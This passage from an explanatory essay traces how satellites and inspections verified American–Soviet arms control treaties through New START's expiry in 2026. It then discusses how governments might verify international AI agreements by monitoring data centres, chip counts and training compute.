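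Carter continued developing an American anti-satellite weapon while negotiating to limit both sides' weapons. Delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978 and in Bern and Vienna in 1979. The Soviets wanted restrictions on the American space shuttle, which could approach and retrieve satellites, and they resisted protecting third countries' satellites. The Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to give up a weapon that the Soviets already had. A ban would have been hard to verify, since the Soviet interceptor was small and flew on a rocket with other uses. The talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In September 1985 an American missile fired from an F-15 fighter destroyed an old American satellite, and Congress then restricted further tests.

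The historian Aaron Bateman argues from newly declassified documents that the satellites Carter called a "stabilizing factor" also served the "Second Offset Strategy", the Pentagon's effort to outweigh larger Soviet forces with advanced technology. The Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), a summary of Bateman's article, links this use to the development of anti-satellite weapons and the space arms competition of the late Cold War. Harris's draft supports the claim that the satellites served this strategy. During the 1973 Middle East war, American signals satellites located Syrian anti-aircraft missiles, and the information was available within two hours. The KENNEN satellite, first launched in 1976, sent its pictures down electronically, so commanders no longer had to wait for film.

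Bateman's evidence fits the later arms competition better than its beginning, because the Soviets had tested their interceptor in 1968, eight years before KENNEN flew. Still, a satellite that can count silos for a treaty can also find targets for a strike, and planners in the country being observed have to consider both uses. Perry found that none of the American reconnaissance satellites had been designed explicitly to verify treaties. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) reports that Soviet and later Russian planners treated the destruction of American satellites as part of a nuclear war.

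### Adding inspectors to satellites

By the 1980s the two governments wanted to limit warheads and mobile missiles, which satellites could not count reliably. A mobile missile can move between photographs or be hidden in a shed. Perry had suggested in 1977 that negotiators might have to consider on-site inspection again.

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Because the first stage of the banned SS-20 looked much like that of the permitted SS-25, American inspectors lived outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it. The treaty also required the Soviets, on request, to open the roofs of the SS-25 shelters within six hours and leave the missiles and launchers in plain view so that a satellite could photograph them.

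START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads. It required each side to broadcast its test telemetry unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The Americans therefore no longer had to reveal which data they could intercept.

| Treaty | Inspections | Data exchange | Telemetry | Displays |
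|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF (1987) | At bases and elimination sites for 13 years; constant watch at one plant in each country | Numbers and locations of missiles, updated every six months | None | Mobile ICBMs in the open, on request |
| START I (1991) | Twelve kinds, including counts of warheads on missiles | Numbers, locations and technical data, updated every six months | Nearly all missile tests | Mobile missiles and bombers in the open, on request |
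| New START (2010) | Up to 18 a year | Six-monthly figures and frequent notifications | Up to five tests a year | Exhibitions of new weapon types |

All three treaties kept the rule against interfering with national technical means. Satellites could watch a whole country and spot sites that looked suspicious, while inspectors could count what was inside buildings at declared sites. Coe and Vaynman argue that these agreements were possible because transparency conflicted less with security in these cases. Some conflict remained, because when the Soviets accepted intrusive inspection in 1987, American officials retreated from their own demand for access anywhere at any time, partly to protect sensitive American sites.

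### The promise in law by December 2026

Most of the treaties that contained the rule have ended. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977 and START I in 2009. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after giving notice in December 2001, and from the INF Treaty in 2019. The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty also protects national technical means, but it has never entered into force. China has signed that treaty without ratifying it and was never a party to the American–Soviet agreements.

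New START repeated the rule in Article X. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which the United States called legally invalid. For the treaty's last three years, the United States again had to rely mainly on its own satellites and other technical means. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

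No replacement followed. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In August, a source cited in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) said that the two sides were holding no dialogue. In September, the Kremlin complained about the delay (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement laid out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

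The rule survives in two agreements on underground nuclear explosions. Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, pointed out that the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty contains it and renews automatically every five years. A companion 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions also contains it. Both treaties have been in force since 1990, and neither government is known to have given notice of withdrawal. However, they protect national technical means only for checking limits on nuclear explosions. Harris observed that some of the same systems also monitored missiles, so the protection may extend further in practice. Russia could reply that a satellite photographing missile bases is not verifying either treaty.

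In February 2024 the United States alleged that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, the most serious recent threat to reconnaissance satellites. Detonating one in orbit could disable thousands of satellites, including many that had nothing to do with a conflict. Placing one there would violate a different agreement from SALT, the Outer Space Treaty, even if Russia never used it. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by Japan and the United States, that reaffirmed the treaty. Russia's own draft, against all weapons in space, then failed twice, according to *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution* (Kuramitsu, 2024).

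Part of the American case concerned a satellite that outside experts identify as Cosmos-2553, launched in February 2022. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics under radiation. An American official replied that its orbit had too little radiation for such accelerated tests. The Americans inferred a hidden purpose from a location that did not suit the declared one, as they had with the radar at Krasnoyarsk. However, a warhead inside a satellite is far harder to see than a radar.

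On 23 November 2026 German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S by the end of the year. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports "unfounded" (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026). The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis cautioned in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* (2026) that the coverage did not preserve the intelligence services' wording, so it was unclear how likely they thought a launch was. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, saw no evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit (Cole, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). However, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had repeated days earlier that Russia was developing such a weapon.

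Russia has also told the United Nations that it will no longer report its military satellites (Gohd, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, 3 December 2026). The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires governments to give basic details of the objects they launch, including their orbits and general functions. Other countries can still track the satellites by radar, but they will have no Russian declaration to compare with what they observe.

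## Remote monitoring of AI compute and the arms control precedent, 2023–2026

In 2023, researchers who want governments to agree on limits to AI began to study closely how arms control agreements had been verified. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked how a government could tell whether a rival was breaking an AI agreement. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The report focuses on the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. A large run can occupy thousands of specialized AI chips for weeks or months. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so governments can track them more easily than the data and algorithms that AI also needs.

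Baker draws only modest lessons from SALT. The report attributes the lack of inspectors to Soviet fears of espionage, and describes the later accusations of cheating as too ambiguous to show how well the monitoring worked. There is no public evidence that either side tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed, which would have been the most serious violation. Perhaps the satellites deterred it, or neither government wanted to cheat on that scale.

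Baker puts more weight on the order in which monitoring grew. The superpowers started with satellites alone and added inspectors later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, also started small, with research reactors. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can tighten when they become willing.

The IAEA's record also shows why outside observation still matters after inspectors arrive. Its early agreements were designed to check declared sites, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. According to Baker, the IAEA learned of hidden facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from national intelligence agencies, and in Syria's case only after Israel had bombed the site. Intelligence agencies could tell inspectors where to look, and other governments were more likely to believe the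 inspectors' findings.

Baker sketches a similar division of labour for AI, as an illustration and not a recommendation. Governments would report the location and identifying number of every advanced AI chip. They would use satellites and other national technical means to search for secret chip factories, undeclared data centres and hidden construction at declared ones. Inspectors would go inside to compare the chips with the declared list and look for tampering. The chips might also keep tamper-evident logs that inspectors could use to check what the chips had computed.

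Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a serious violation needs M chips out of a total of N, then the number n that they must pick at random to have a probability p of finding at least one is

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Baker assumed a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips. If a violation took 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would need about 58,000 checks a year for a 90 percent chance of catching it. If it took only 10,000 chips, they would need about 580,000 checks. Baker estimated very roughly that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year. Because inspectors would sample only declared chips, the calculation is reassuring only if satellites or informants have already made a large undeclared site unlikely.

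Baker also lists similarities between the nuclear and AI problems. Reactors and data centres both have permitted and forbidden uses, companies as well as governments would have to comply, and inspectors would work close to valuable secrets. But leaders negotiated nuclear agreements after seeing what the weapons could do, while some AI risks are still speculative. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, while computing leaves no obvious equivalent. AI inspectors might also have to examine software, which nuclear inspectors did not. AI is easier in one respect, because far fewer suppliers make advanced chips than handle uranium.

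Baker was unsure how much secret information AI inspectors would need to see. Governments might refuse to let them in if they needed to see too much, given the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control.

### A wider meaning for "national technical means"

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses "national technical means" more broadly than the SALT negotiators did. It applies the term to any method that a government can use without the approval of the country it suspects, and includes five such methods.

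| Method | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Operators can hide or disguise a site |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, or forbidden work at known ones | Governments can cut insiders off |
| Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests many chips | Estimates are coarse, and operators can mask power use |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | Misses chips made at home |
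| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buyers can conceal who they are |

Only remote sensing closely resembles what the SALT agreements protected. As a precedent for whistleblowing, Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in securities cases. A government could also pay an informant in a rival's data centre, but it could not protect that person from dismissal or prison. The precedent for energy monitoring is the work of economists who compared China's energy use with its reported economic growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues suggest using devices to measure activity on the electricity grid or obtaining grid data "via espionage".

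Espionage of this kind would probably mean breaking into a utility's computers, and it is doubtful that an intruder could claim the protection satellites had. Article XII of the ABM Treaty protected only lawful means. Satellites and the stations that intercepted Soviet telemetry stayed outside Soviet territory, whereas a computer intruder enters machines inside the other country, usually breaking its criminal law. Governments disagree about whether copying data this way also violates international law. Under a clause like Article XII, the target could therefore block the intrusion and still claim to be honouring the agreement.

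A duty not to interfere would make little sense for computer intrusion. A government that left an intruder alone would have to leave a known security hole open, and criminals or other spies might use it too. Access that lets a government check a training run might also let it copy or sabotage the model. Governments will presumably keep spying on each other's computers, as they used agents alongside satellites during the Cold War, but without a treaty that protects the practice.

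Satellites are a much easier case. Wasil and colleagues propose commitments like those in START to stop governments from interfering with remote sensing. Baker quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, recalling that non-interference was "one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement".

An AI agreement would still need its own clause against interfering with monitoring satellites, because the surviving clauses in arms control treaties cover only nuclear explosions and do not bind China. Drafters would also have to decide whether to protect commercial satellites, which now supply most of the public evidence about data centres. Copying the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment would achieve less, because it exempted existing construction practices, and data centres are already built with roofs that hide their equipment from satellites.

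### What satellites show of a data centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used two sites to test what ordinary visible-light photographs can reveal about large data centres. "Large" here means able to draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts of power.

The first case was a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 its builder, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but outsiders could use the images to question its announcement.

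The second case was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that the AI company xAI was already operating. Aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, although, according to the study, xAI's permits allowed only 15. After public complaints the company began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting turbines against a permit is much like counting missile silos against a treaty, since turbines and silos are both large, outdoors and hard to move. But the photographs that revealed the extra turbines were taken from an aeroplane, which a rival government could not fly over Memphis without permission.

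The study found satellite photographs better for following construction at a known data centre than for finding new ones, because data centres can look like other industrial buildings. Photographs also cannot show the chips inside. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips, and their power use, are hard to determine from images. The study accepts this about the chips but argues that broad estimates of capacity are possible. Heat-sensing satellites may improve these estimates, and a commercial one launched in March 2026 can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across.

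The research organization Epoch AI routinely makes such estimates. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power is used inside. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and measure the fans. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, they estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They expect an estimate of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

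At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 data centres, with 15,700 MW of power for computing equipment. On 3 December it estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. This figure does not measure how well satellites find hidden sites, because Epoch learns of many data centres from news reports, company announcements and other databases, and deliberately leaves out most that opened before 2024. A government hiding a data centre would not announce it, but its rivals' intelligence agencies would have informants and sharper images than Epoch can buy.

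Private monitoring of this kind has the advantage of needing no one's permission. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and rated a public database of open sources as one of the easiest to copy for AI. Krawec rated compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre as much less feasible, because they would require an authority with the power to demand them. These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, so a highly rated database may still miss a determined violator.

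Epoch has also applied its method in China, where fewer public records are available to it. Its analysts infer whether a building is operating partly by looking for the streaks of colour that moving fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026, they saw water vapour above the cooling towers of one building at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. A second building had no vapour and still had a crane over it, so they counted only the first as operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August the site had 170 MW of power for computing and as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

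SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre that Epoch knows of, has 1,246 MW of power and the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s. The Huawei site has about one-seventh of that power but only about one-eighteenth of the computing capacity. The gap comes from the chips, which Epoch has to infer from evidence such as who owns the site and when it opened. The pictures might look the same if Huawei had quietly installed better chips.

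### From electricity to computation

Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it performs. Suppose, with illustrative values, that a data centre can draw 1,000 MW. Cooling and other overheads take some of this, so the analyst divides by 1.2, the factor that Epoch normally uses for companies such as Google and Amazon. That leaves about 833 MW for computing equipment. If each chip, with its share of the servers and networking, needs 2 kilowatts, then

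833 MW ÷ 2 kW ≈ 417,000 chips

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the operator gets 40 percent of that in practice, then over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site can perform

417,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This limit on what the site could train in 90 days assumes those chips and that rate of use. On Epoch's figures, the chips in Colossus 2 perform nearly five times as many operations per watt, counted at the low numerical precision now common in training. With those chips, the same 1,000 MW would yield about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A government that can see only the power equipment has to allow for the best chips its rival might have.

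The result also does not show what the chips were doing. An operator can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer the public's questions with an old one. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* cites the operator's own description of the campus as evidence of training at a site in Ulanqab, China. A large site may also serve several developers. In August 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the Memphis site, so the site's total capacity would overstate the computing power any one of them could use for a model.

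### Smaller sites and rules that satellites cannot check

Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The data centre in the example could do that much computation in 17 hours. A site drawing only 8 MW, far smaller than those the Federation of American Scientists considered, could do it in 90 days, so satellites alone could not enforce a limit that low. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be easier to enforce, because a violator would need about 770 MW for 90 days with the example's chips, though only about 160 MW with chips like those in Colossus 2.

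Even a very large training run may not need a large site. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to spread one run over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. It also assumes that algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of computing produces a much more capable model. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so that the report's proposals would still work if monitoring turned out to be difficult.

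Baker proposes lowering the permitted amount of computing as algorithms improve. This keeps the limit meaningful but extends it to smaller data centres, which satellites are less likely to find. However, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest computing capacity at any one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Remote monitoring therefore seems most useful against a government trying to build the most powerful model, and much less useful against one trying to match what the leaders built a few years earlier.

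Satellite images could not show whether a developer was following some rules, whatever the facility's size. One of Baker's examples is a rule that developers must stop training a model once it reaches a certain skill at cyberattacks. A developer's buildings could look the same whether it stopped or carried on. Harack and colleagues conclude that monitoring without the other state's cooperation is "of limited use" for checking what computers are doing, though it can show in broad terms how a country is investing in chips and power.

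They think rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put specialized verification hardware in data centres and run tests in a separate data centre that both sides had checked, without exposing either side's secrets. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then, partly because the systems move around and partly because militaries would not want anyone to examine them.
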